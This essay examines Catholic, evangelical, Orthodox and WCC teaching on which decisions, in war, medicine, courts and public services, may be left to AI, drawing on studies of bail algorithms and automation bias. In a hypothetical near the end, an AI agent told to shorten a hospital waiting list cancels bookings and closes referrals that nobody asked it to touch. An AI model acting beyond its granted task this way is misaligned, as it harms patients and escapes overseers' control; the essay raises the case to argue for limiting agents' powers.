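Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons might protect civilians better than human soldiers do, most fully in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). If he is right, following Leo's rule will lead to more civilian deaths.

Arkin starts with the behaviour of soldiers, who are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful, and who shoot early because waiting could kill them. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property needlessly. Fewer than half agreed that soldiers should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. People under stress also see what they expect to see. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian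 airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was diving towards them, although their instruments showed it climbing.

A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until the target's identification is certain, even if the enemy destroys it. It also doesn't get angry, as a soldier might when a friend dies. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component between the targeting software and the weapon that blocks any shot that would break the encoded laws of war. He claimed that such robots could do better than human soldiers, though not that they would be perfect, and he has supported a moratorium on their use until engineers can show that they can do better.

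More recent evidence strengthens his point about humans. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Ukraine's Kherson province, and it classed the killings as crimes against humanity. The operators killed people they could see on screen, which also complicates Leo's claim that technology which lets people attack "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict.

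The evidence about machines is much thinner. Legal experts and software engineers told a British parliamentary committee in 2023 that AI could not judge the context of combat and probably never would, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. AI has improved so much since then that their prediction deserves little weight. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that advanced battlefield technologies were increasing the risk to civilians, but they did not compare autonomous weapons with soldiers. No army has published such a comparison, which would require both to face similar fighting and independent investigators to count the dead.

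Arkin's proposal also depends on the hardest part of the task, because the governor can block an unlawful shot only if the system has already recognised the facts that make it unlawful. Software can learn to recognise a tank, but the law often depends on what a person is doing or intends. A fighter who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a farmer with an old rifle may never have been one. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigned early for a ban, argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that the law itself presupposes human judgement in such cases. He was answering scholars who doubted that a ban was wise.

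Leo replies in paragraph 198 by rejecting the idea of "artificial moral agents" that would replace human judgement, and he would reject it even if they made fewer mistakes than humans. This will not persuade a critic who doubts the incapacity argument. Someone whose daughter died because a soldier panicked may find no comfort in being told that at least a person decided.

He has another reply, which non-Catholics can assess. A weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike may also lead to more strikes, because leaders risk fewer of their own soldiers. If machines halved the civilian deaths per strike and commanders ordered three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50 percent. The American bishops call it laudable to reduce the danger to troops, but they fear that it makes war seem to require little sacrifice.

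Nobody knows whether those numbers would turn out that way. Leo overstates the point in paragraph 197 by treating the growing ease of deployment as itself a violation of last resort. A government violates last resort when it fights before it has to. Owning a weapon that is easy to deploy tempts it to do so, but is not itself a violation. Reichberg adds that the threshold for using force can also be too high. No country would risk its own troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, and he asks what might have happened if countries could have sent autonomous weapons instead.

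The rule is easier to defend when the alternative to an autonomous weapon is a soldier assisted by software, rather than a frightened soldier on his own. An army could use Arkin's governor without giving a robot the power to fire. The software would block a soldier's shot when it detected a child or a raised white flag, but only a soldier could start an attack. Reichberg similarly suggests using AI to identify and protect non-combatants near a battlefield. These uses of AI would bring much of the benefit Arkin hopes for without letting a machine decide to kill.

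It would not work when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, because nobody can then examine the target. An autonomous drone might still pick out the right target, but under paragraph 198 it would have to hold its fire, even if the gun it was sent to destroy kept shelling a town.

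## Which decisions in medicine, work, public services and courts are reserved to humans?

Outside war, Catholic teaching is strictest about decisions on treating patients, which the Vatican departments say people should never delegate to AI. Popes and Vatican officials have issued warnings of varying strength about decisions on loans, jobs, welfare benefits and prison terms. Leo XIV has also demanded that people be able to challenge these decisions.

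### From the sickbed to the benefits office

The table puts the rules side by side, with the ban on machine killing in the last row for comparison.

| Decision | Source | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to treat a patient | *Antiqua et Nova* 74 | The decision stays with a person | Absolute |
| Who receives scarce care | *Antiqua et Nova* 75 | No selection by AI based mainly on cost or efficiency | Firm, but only about the criteria |
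| How to do one's own job | *Antiqua et Nova* 70 | AI assists human judgement and does not replace it | General principle |
| Employment, credit and public services | *Magnifica Humanitas* 102 and 105 | No full delegation, and a way to challenge the decision | Warning, with a firm demand for challenge |
| Social and economic scoring | *Antiqua et Nova* 94 | Caution about delegating judgements | Caution |
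| Whether a prisoner may serve his sentence at home | Francis to the G7 | The machine should not have the last word | Warning |
| Whether to kill in war | *Magnifica Humanitas* 198 | No entrusting of the decision to artificial systems | Absolute |

The Vatican departments' line about work concerns what AI does to workers, who may lose skills, come under automated surveillance and end up with rigid, repetitive tasks (paragraph 67). The departments wanted workers such as nurses and machinists to keep using their own judgement. The line does not settle who should decide to hire or dismiss them, a subject that Leo takes up in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

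The rule's strictness depends more on the field than on the harm a wrong decision would do. The absolute rule covers a doctor choosing between two similar antibiotics, while an official who stops a disabled man's only income falls under a warning, even though he could lose his home if she is wrong. The departments don't explain the difference. They may have been thinking of how much sick people depend on those who care for them, since in paragraph 73 they also object to leaving patients with a machine instead of a human being.

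The departments asked only for caution about decisions like the bank's refusal of the baker's loan, but Leo's encyclical, a document of higher rank, warns against handing such decisions over completely. An automatic refusal that no officer reads looks like full delegation. The bank could reply that the software doesn't make the final decision, because the baker can appeal to an officer.

The strength of that reply depends on the appeal system, and most people don't appeal. KFF, an American health-policy research group, studied requests for treatment under Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the public insurance for older Americans. In 2023 patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of refusals, and the insurers reversed 81.7 per cent of those, wholly or in part. The figures cover refusals by people as well as by software, and the refusals that nobody appealed may have been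 sounder. Still, a right to challenge mainly protects people who know about it and have the strength to use it.

### Leo XIV's warnings of August and September 2026

On 28 August, three months after the encyclical, Leo XIV (2026) addressed members of an institute for people who study and run public administration. The Holy See is itself a member. In *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, he said that one of today's serious problems is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines".

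Leo did not list the decisions. The phrase could mean matters of life and death, or anything that shapes how a person lives. The wider meaning seems more likely for this audience, because far more administrators decide who gets a pension, a residence permit or a council flat than decide who lives. Leo also complained that a few large companies hold these tools and that the state struggles to regulate them. A benefits office faces that problem if its software supplier keeps the workings secret, because officials then cannot explain a refusal to the person who challenges it.

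At his general audience of 16 September, Pope Leo XIV warned about growing used to leaving decisions of conscience to algorithms. AFP's *Pope Warns About Growing Reliance On Algorithms* (2026) reports that he also mentioned relationships becoming less personal and more virtual. His teaching was on *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church in the modern world. According to Aleteia's *Léon XIV appelle à remettre la dignité humaine au cœur* (2026), he gave three criteria for judging the projects that shape a society: human dignity, social justice, and free participation in building the common good. A housing office could allocate flats accurately and still do badly on participation if neither tenants nor officials had any say in what the software took into account.

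The habit Leo described is hard to catch with a rule, because an office can gradually start delegating decisions without ever choosing to. Dutch tax officials used a risk model to pick out childcare-benefit claims for checking. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who reviewed a high-risk claim had its score but no information about why the model had flagged it. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the wider affair in January 2021.

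### What counts as treating a patient?

Taken literally, the rule on treatment decisions would forbid some devices that few people would want to give up. Some insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes adjust the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm, even if the patient is unconscious. Some of these devices follow fairly simple rules and may not count as AI, but adding a learning algorithm to the pump would hardly make it objectionable.

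The departments' reasons seem to leave room for the pump. In paragraph 74 they want professionals to make "well-reasoned and ethically grounded choices", respect the patient's dignity and obtain informed consent. A doctor who prescribes the pump has made such a choice. She knows what it adjusts and within which limits, the patient has agreed, and either of them can switch it off. One can infer that the treatment decision is to use the device within those limits, and that the dose at 3.05 in the morning only carries it out. The crew of a missile-defence battery can justify using its automatic mode in the same way.

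The same reasoning becomes dangerous if people apply it too broadly. A hospital might ask patients to sign one general consent and then let a system run their whole care, on the grounds that the doctor chose the system. But the doctor could not predict what the system would do to any patient, so she would have decided very little. The insulin pump is acceptable because its task is narrow and its limits are known.

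Diagnosis is harder to classify. The departments welcome AI that assists healthcare providers with diagnostic work (paragraph 72). In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal, so no radiologist looks at those images. A patient may be sent home because the software found nothing wrong, and if it missed a tumour, it has delayed her treatment, even though in one sense it made no treatment decision. The arrangement fits the rule badly if the report ends the investigation, and better if the doctor who ordered the X-ray still examines the patient and can ask a radiologist to look at the image.

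### Fourteen patients and ten beds

Suppose 14 patients in one hospital need intensive care on the same night and there are 10 beds. A tool ranks the patients using their records. Somebody has decided what the ranking measures before any doctor sees the list. The table gives invented figures for three of the patients.

| Patient | Chance of survival with a bed | Chance without one | Gain from the bed | Days needed | Gain per day |
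|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 4 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 55% | 10% | 45 points | 15 | 3 |
| Clara | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 4 | 5 |

Anna comes first if the tool ranks patients by survival, Ben if it ranks them by how much the bed would help, and Clara if it ranks them by help per day of bed use. All three rankings use the same predictions, so choosing between them would be a moral decision even if the software were perfectly accurate. People have to make that decision, and the hospital should be able to name who made it.

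Gain per day is a measure of efficiency, so a hospital that let AI select patients mainly on that basis would break the rule in paragraph 75, where the departments reject selection "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency". They also quote a principle that using resources well means "not penalizing the most fragile", and Ben is the most fragile of the three.

If patients like Clara are waiting, admitting Ben under that rule would lead to more deaths on average. In the 15 days that Ben needs, one bed could serve almost four such patients in turn, saving an average of 0.75 lives, against 0.45 for Ben. The departments do not discuss this trade-off. But the word "predominantly" allows a doctor to consider length of stay along with other factors, for instance when two patients would benefit equally.

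Now suppose the hospital uses the tool to rank patients by how much each would gain from a bed. The doctor on duty uses the ranking to support her own judgement. She looks at all 14 patients and spends most of her time on those near the cut-off. A woman of 70 is in eleventh place, and her record lists oxygen at home, which lowers her score. The doctor asks the woman's daughter and learns that her mother used it for two weeks after an infection, years ago. The doctor moves the woman up to ninth and writes down why. The man who was tenth is now eleventh, so the doctor must also be able to explain that decision to his family.

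At another hospital, the bed-management system admits the top ten patients as soon as the list is ready. This is open delegation, and paragraph 74 forbids it.

A third hospital sends the doctor the list with the top ten patients already ticked. She can change it, but she must justify every change in writing, while accepting the list takes one click. Managers review the changes each month. It is three in the morning, and she has other patients. She can still decide, but the ranking will stand unless she accepts extra work and some risk to herself, so the hospital is now using the tool to delegate the decision rather than support it. A simple check is to ask her the next day why the patient in eleventh place did not get a bed, and see whether she can give any reason other than his rank.

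This line between support and delegation is an inference from the departments' demand for well-reasoned choices. It also applies to some arrangements that don't involve AI. During the 2020 pandemic, hospitals drew up written triage protocols, partly to spare bedside doctors from choosing between their own patients. If nobody may depart from a protocol, the doctor has as little to decide as with the ticked list, though a committee of people wrote the protocol. A protocol that a second doctor can set aside for a stated reason fits paragraph 74 better.

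### A program in the courtroom

*Antiqua et Nova* does not discuss courts separately. The main Catholic statement on court decisions is still Francis's G7 example of a judge who uses a program's prediction in deciding whether to grant a prisoner home confinement. The judge signs the order, so formally the program only supports the decision, but in practice its prediction could determine the outcome.

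Many people would welcome a program making such decisions if it judged better than a human. The best-known evidence is about bail. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm using data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They looked mainly at whether defendants returned to court, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk that they would not.

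A fair comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. But cases reach judges more or less by chance, and some judges release more people than others. The researchers therefore started with defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to choose the riskiest of them to jail, hypothetically, until as many people were jailed as under a stricter judge. They then compared how many of the rest failed to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge did.

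The algorithm did much better than the judges. It could cut failures to appear by up to an estimated 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to an estimated 41.9 per cent with no more failures to appear. Judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed their court dates.

These results are a serious problem for a religious argument that appeals to mercy. If a city jails 1,000 people to await trial, then by the upper estimate 419 of them could have been at home without any increase in missed court dates. A prisoner's wife might well prefer the algorithm to a judge who feels compassion but misjudges the risk.

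The study was a simulation on old cases, and later findings are more mixed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

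In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk score and recommendation in only some cases. The recommendations did not noticeably improve his decisions about cash bail. Replacing him with the score would have made those decisions worse, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it. A large language model also made worse decisions than the judge.

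The Wisconsin algorithm uses only a few facts about a defendant's age, charge and record, while the New York one was trained on hundreds of thousands of cases. A newer system might be more accurate than either. Most judges probably don't predict better than software, so it would be unwise for the Church to base its position on the hope that they do.

Its better answer is that a bail decision includes more than a prediction. Somebody has to decide how large a risk of a missed court date justifies jailing a person who has not been convicted, and what to do about a mother whose children would be left alone. Software can apply the answers, but it cannot owe the defendant an explanation. Even so, ignoring a good prediction does not make a judge's decision more humane. The study of overrides suggests that courts should check which judges improve on the software and require all judges to give reasons.

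A court could also let software order release in low-risk cases but require a judge to hear the case before anyone is jailed. This fits the mercy argument, which is no objection to automatic decisions in a person's favour, and it would keep some of the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues found. Automatic release is less safe than automatic loan approval, though, because releasing a violent man may endanger someone else, so a judge should hear those cases whatever the software recommends. No such scheme appears in the Vatican texts.

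### When approval is empty

Another objection is that people should make these decisions but may not do so in practice, because of automation bias. This is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. If this bias is strong enough, having a doctor or judge review the output adds delay and cost without adding human judgement.

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model that they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. All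 the doctors had taken a 20-hour course in using AI, which included checking its output.

In another experiment, Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led an expert to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make them more severe. Leo is right to ask for enough time to judge, but this suggests that time alone won't prevent such errors.

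People may also lose the ability to check. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. It still gives some support to the departments' complaint that AI can deskill workers, and to their advice in paragraph 46 against becoming overly dependent on it.

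These studies cast doubt on treating a reviewer's signature as proof of human control, but none of them found that human review is worthless. The Pakistani doctors who received bad advice still got most of their diagnoses right, and the pathologists did better with AI than without it. An institution that wants to follow the Catholic rule has to find out whether its reviewers catch errors. It could, for example, mix a few wrong recommendations with real ones in a test that doesn't affect patients, and count how many the reviewers stop.

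It can also change the order of work. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice, such as asking them for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did. Participants liked them less, which may be why software makers seldom build them in. In the triage case, the doctor could list the patients she would leave without a bed before she sees the ranking, and then examine every difference closely.

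### How far does "irreversible" reach?

Leo's ban on entrusting irreversible decisions to machines appears in a passage about weapons, but it is reasonable to apply it outside war. His reasons matter just as much when a surgeon considers an amputation, and his October remarks on human oversight also covered decisions about freedom. This broader reading is still an inference, and a cautious reader could confine the ban to war.

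The word "irreversible" needs some limit, because almost everything is irreversible in a trivial sense. A machine may post a letter, for example, even though nobody can unsend it. To be reserved to humans, a decision must also be serious for somebody.

It also makes more sense to ask whether a later correction would restore what the person lost than whether the decision can be formally reversed. By that standard, amputating a limb, switching off a ventilator and deporting someone to a country where he may be killed are all irreversible. Wrongful detention is at least partly irreversible, because a court can free a man it wrongly jailed before trial but cannot give him back the three weeks or the job he lost. The baker's refusal is usually reversible, since the bank can lend her the money next week, unless by then she has lost the lease on her shop.

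This reading would make the table at the start of the section more coherent, because the strict rule would depend more on the harm a decision could do than on its field. The rule would cover an official who stops a disabled man's income when the man is about to lose his home, and a judge whenever she sends someone to jail. It would cover a doctor's choice between similar antibiotics only because paragraph 74 requires it. But this reading would also turn several of Francis's and Leo's warnings into prohibitions, and Leo has not said that he intends this.

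### An agent that acts without being asked

The rules so far assume that a person hands over a decision. But an AI agent takes actions itself, so it can make decisions that nobody meant to hand over.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to shorten the waiting list for heart scans and gives it access to the booking system and the mail. The agent finds 60 patients who have not confirmed their appointments, cancels their bookings, sends them letters and closes their referrals. By morning the list is shorter, but one of the patients removed had not confirmed because he was in another hospital with chest pain.

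Nobody told the agent to cancel anything. The departments touch on this problem in paragraph 45, where they write that AI systems pursue goals humans assigned them, sometimes in ways humans cannot reconstruct. In August, Leo questioned whether people will be able to control such machines at all. Neither text contains a rule for actions that nobody requested, so what follows is inference.

The hospital could not excuse itself by saying it never delegated the cancellations. Under paragraph 46, it is responsible for the power it has delegated, and it delegated power when it gave the agent access to the booking system. The moral decision therefore comes earlier than in the triage case. It is made when somebody chooses what the agent can do. If people may not delegate a decision, they should not give an agent the means to carry it out on its own.

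The agent could draft the cancellations and leave a member of staff to send them. It could move a booking by itself if moving it back is easy, but it could not close a referral. Sorting actions by reversibility has a weakness, because several reversible steps can add up to an irreversible loss. Staff can rebook the man's appointment in a minute, but if the next free place is in three months, they cannot give him back the time he loses waiting. And if the agent presents all 60 cancellations for approval at once, the clerk who approves them has the same problem as the doctor with the ticked list.

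An agent could sometimes save a life by acting without being asked. For example, an agent monitoring a ward at night might detect that a pump is giving a patient ten times the prescribed dose of morphine while the nurse is busy with an emergency. The agent should raise the alarm, but whether it may stop the pump depends on what the hospital decided beforehand. If doctors have approved an emergency stop for that kind of overdose, the agent resembles the implanted defibrillator, and the nurse can restart the pump when she arrives. If nobody has considered the case, a strict reading of paragraph 74 would allow the agent only to keep sounding the alarm while the overdose continues. Doctors therefore have good reason to consider the case before they connect the agent to the pumps.

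## Where do other Christian churches agree and differ?

Most of the other churches that have written about AI agree with the Catholic Church that only human beings answer to God for a decision, whatever tools they used to reach it, but they draw different conclusions from this. The World Council of Churches wants governments to ban some autonomous weapons, while an influential group of American evangelicals accepts AI in combat if people oversee it. Hardly any of these churches have a rule for decisions such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

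### Accountability that nobody can give away

Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the Bible's authority and personal conversion. They have no central office, so their leaders often state shared positions in signed statements. The main one on this subject is *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention released in Washington on 11 April 2019. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), about 65 people endorsed it at first, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear, and the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw. Their signatures do not bind the churches they lead.

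Each of the twelve articles affirms some things and denies others. Article 3 affirms the use of AI to inform and aid moral decisions. It denies that people "can or should cede" their moral accountability to any AI that will ever exist, because God will judge only humanity, for its own actions and those of its tools.

"Can" and "should" mean different things here. If accountability cannot be ceded, a bank manager who tells herself that the software is responsible for refusing the baker will still answer to God for the refusal. "Should" means that she ought not to try to cede it. Neither claim requires her to open the baker's file, so she could let the software refuse everyone above 15 per cent as long as she accepted that the refusals were hers. The article also assigns humans alone the responsibility for moral decision-making, which comes closer to a rule about who decides but may only mean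 that humans take the blame. In practice, the article offers about as much protection as the Rome Call's principle of responsibility.

The signatories also wrote that AI's determinations often match or exceed human ability, and they wanted people to use it to find and remove bias in human decisions, according to Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the statement was strong in theology but less so on practical issues. A loan officer who read Article 3 would learn that he is accountable, but not how carefully he has to examine a file.

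Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention returned to the subject at their annual meeting in New Orleans in June 2023. In *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, they declared that humans alone, as moral agents created by God, bear responsibility for developing and using such tools. They asked leaders in government and industry to regulate and use AI with the utmost care, but did not name any decision that a person must make. Such resolutions are not binding, but The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) calls them a serious sign of the denomination's consensus.

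None of the eleven resolutions proposed for the 2026 meeting in Orlando was about AI as such, judging by the titles in the Florida Baptist Convention's *Resolutions Committee releases slate for 2026 SBC Annual Meeting* (2026). The closest was about why churches should gather in person in a digital age. Alabama's state Baptist convention, which governs itself, passed its own resolution on AI in November 2026. Yaffee (2026), in *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, quotes its definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that generates decisions or actions, so it would cover AI agents. Alabama's Baptists warned people not to trust AI as a replacement for human wisdom and responsibility. Like Leo XIV, they worried about speed, and they asked elected leaders not to let AI develop faster than people can test and govern it.

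### Why the 2019 statement allows AI in war

In the article on war, the signatories deny that people can delegate human agency or moral culpability to AI. They also say any lethal action "conducted or substantially enabled by AI must employ human oversight or review", as quoted in The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots*.

The word "conducted" suggests they expected AI to carry out some lethal actions itself. "Oversight or review" is looser than Leo's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to artificial systems. It could mean an officer watching a group of drones that he can recall, or a lawyer studying the strike the next morning. The statement comes close to Leo's position if "human agency" means that a person must make each decision to kill, but an army could comply with much less if it means only that a person remains answerable.

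On the second reading, the denial and the permission are consistent. A gunner who fires a guided missile is responsible for the strike even though the missile steers itself. The signatories object to soldiers blaming the weapon, but they have reason under just war theory to want good weapons.

Jason Thacker, who developed the statement, had given that reason in Christianity Today's *Google Employees Protest AI Weapons. Christians Might Too* (2018). Google employees had objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to pick out possible targets in drone video, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Thacker respected their protest but did not share their conclusion. He began with the dignity of all people, including enemies, since God made everyone in his image. He argued that Christians should also seek justice for the oppressed, which sometimes means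 war. He traced just war theory to Augustine's reading of Romans 13, where Paul describes the ruler as God's servant who punishes wrongdoers. The theory forbids indiscriminate force, so more accurate weapons can help soldiers obey it. He concluded that people should pursue these tools if they hope to defend the oppressed.

He also worried that soldiers would come to see their enemies as blips on a screen. He foresaw that the Pentagon's policy of keeping a human in the decision might not last if rivals fielded faster weapons. He did not settle what Christians should accept then, which is the hardest case for his argument. If an army would lose because its officers take time to decide, an evangelical would have to choose between protecting the people it defends and keeping a person in charge of the killing.

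The Gospel Coalition, a network of evangelical churches, published an article that draws the opposite conclusion from the same statement and the same theory. The article argues that God gave humans a moral sense for telling a threat from a bystander, that no pattern-matching algorithm can have one, and that Christians should therefore lead the campaign for a ban. Part of this disagreement is factual. Thacker assumed that AI reduces accidental killing. Independent Catholic News reports that civil society groups claimed in a joint statement of June 2026, which the World Council of Churches signed, that actual deployments have made war more violent and destructive. Just war theory cannot settle who is right without a published comparison of machines with soldiers.

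Andrew Walker, an ethicist at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, took a stricter position than the 2019 statement. He wrote *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* for National Review in March 2026, as the war between the United States and Iran began. He argued that AI may identify targets and combine intelligence, but that a human being must authorise the killing before the shot is fired, because a later review would not be enough.

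Walker cited Genesis 9:6, which says that whoever sheds a man's blood, "by man shall his blood be shed". The verse is weak support because it is about punishing murder, and most enemy soldiers are not murderers. He also argued that killing ought to weigh on somebody, because the burden keeps soldiers humane and a machine cannot feel it. This argument is better, and people without his faith can assess it. It would also count against an officer who approves 180 targets in an hour, or one every 20 seconds, since he hardly has time to feel anything about any of them. But Walker's rule, as he words it, requires only a human authorisation, so this officer would satisfy it.

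### What the World Council of Churches would ban

The World Council of Churches (WCC) brings together more than 350 Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, but not the Catholic Church. Its committees can speak and campaign but cannot bind the member churches. On 25 November 2019 its executive committee adopted a minute on "killer robots", and the council has urged its members to press their governments for an international ban, according to the World Council of Churches (2024). In 2021 the WCC joined the Catholic peace group Pax Christi Northern California and the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai in rejecting the development of fully autonomous weapons. Ekklesia (2021) reported that they cited the dignity of the person and the worth of human life, and were concerned about policing as well as war.

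A joint statement published by the World Council of Churches (WCC, 2023) has a more precise scope. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that cannot be used with meaningful human control. Governments would regulate weapons with limited autonomy so that people keep such control over the use of force. This handles the missile-defence battery better than Leo's ban on entrusting irreversible decisions to machines, because the battery targets missiles rather than people. The WCC's position is also stricter than the evangelicals' in one respect, because it would ban an autonomous weapon that targets people even if an officer supervised it throughout.

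The table applies the main positions to three earlier cases. The entries are inferences from the wording.

| Position | Automatic refusal of the baker | 180 targets approved in an hour | Missile battery on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical statement, 2019 | Allowed if people accept accountability | Probably allowed, since an officer reviews each target | Allowed with oversight |
| WCC joint statement, 2023 | Not covered | No outright ban, but the officer lacks meaningful control | Allowed under regulation |
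| Walker, 2026 | Not covered | Allowed as worded | Allowed, since nobody is the target |
| Leo XIV, 2026 | Warning against full delegation | Forbidden | Probably allowed |

The World Council of Churches' *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026) argues that machines can never acquire the moral reasoning, empathy and understanding of context that consequential decisions need. This is close to the Catholic incapacity argument, but it is a stronger claim than the Vatican departments' remark about what AI cannot "currently" do. It faces the same functionalist objection.

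Outside war, the WCC has said less about who decides. In 2023 its central committee asked churches to press for regulation and accountability. In September 2025 the council and five Christian communions issued a communiqué on AI after 45 church leaders and scholars met in South Korea. Their main concern was that technology deepens global inequality, according to the World Council of Churches' *Faith leaders call for "spiritual revolution" to counter AI-driven global inequality* (2025). In June 2026 Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, the German Lutheran bishop who chairs the central committee, called responsibility the central characteristic of how humans handle AI and an indispensable part of their relationship to God, according to the World Council of Churches' *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence* (2026). He agrees on this point with Southern Baptists,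 whose churches do not belong to the WCC.

### Canterbury, Constantinople and Moscow

The Church of England has concentrated on jobs. In February 2024 its General Synod overwhelmingly approved a motion affirming the dignity of purposeful work, paid or unpaid (Church of England, 2024). The motion addresses AI's effects on workers but leaves open which decisions people must make. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who introduced the motion, had earlier sat on a House of Lords committee on AI. In 2018 the committee proposed that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings, but this was a recommendation to Parliament and is not church teaching.

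Sarah Mullally, the Archbishop of Canterbury, secured a Lords debate on AI on 5 June 2026. She told the House that people have dignity not in spite of their weaknesses but "in many ways because of and through them", as quoted in the Anglican Centre in Rome's *Anglican responses to Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Anglican Ink's *Mullally to the Lords on AI* (2026) found that she agreed with Pope Leo on the human person but noted "a telling silence on war".

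Orthodox Christians have no official doctrine on AI yet, according to OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI*. Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople warned of an "impending robotocracy" at Athens University in May 2025, and Newsday reported his appeal to "the absolute priority of the person over systems". But he also called AI promising and expected the relevant institutions to provide an ethical and legal framework for it, according to *Technology and AI* by the Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate.

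Patriarch Kirill of Moscow emphasizes faith more than law. In September 2024 he told a cultural forum in St Petersburg that AI could be a blessing or a threat, and that humanity risked catastrophe if it lost its religious and moral values, according to www1.ru's *Патриарх Кирилл предрек апокалипсис* (2024). His church has since begun to study AI, and its Supreme Church Council heard a report on the subject from the chairman of its bioethics commission in June 2025, according to the Moscow Patriarchate's *Le patriarche Cyrille préside une séance du Haut-Conseil ecclésiastique* (2025).

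The two patriarchates, which have been out of communion since 2018, differ more sharply about war. Constantinople's 2020 document on social ethics states that the Orthodox Church never developed a just war theory. Moscow's bishops set out the Western criteria for a just war in their social teaching of 2000. A theologian in Moscow could therefore adopt Thacker's argument for better targeting more easily than one in Constantinople could.

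### Different reasons for keeping people in charge

All these churches appeal to the image of God, but they draw different arguments from it. In their 2023 resolution, Southern Baptists rejected the assumption that being human rests "merely in human capacities" and described it as a status that God grants. The Vatican departments agree that human dignity does not depend on ability, but their case against machine judgement depends on whether software is able to understand and choose.

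The Baptist argument can hold no matter how far AI advances, because a program that reasoned better than every judge would still lack the status. A Baptist therefore does not need to refute functionalists. But the argument will persuade only people who believe that God granted the status. And although it explains why the bank owes the baker respect, it does not show that respect requires a human loan officer.

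Stewardship partly fills the gap. The evangelical signatories wrote that God entrusted dominion over creation "solely to humanity", so nobody may use technology to usurp it. A steward looks after what belongs to someone else and has to account for it. This is a strong reason for accountability but a weaker one for making every decision in person, since stewards have always used deputies. In Genesis, Potiphar leaves his whole household to Joseph and no longer concerns himself with it. An evangelical can reply that Joseph could answer for his conduct, as he did when he refused Potiphar's wife, but that software cannot, so whoever uses it has to watch it more closely than Potiphar watched Joseph.

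Many modern Orthodox theologians start from personhood. They use the Greek word *hypostasis* both for each person of the Trinity and for what is unique in each human being. John Zizioulas, a Greek bishop who died in 2023, argued that a person exists only in free communion with God and others. *Theology of Decision-making and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from an Orthodox university in Moscow, applies the theology of the person to human and machine decisions, and traces a theology of decision-making to God's eternal judgement.

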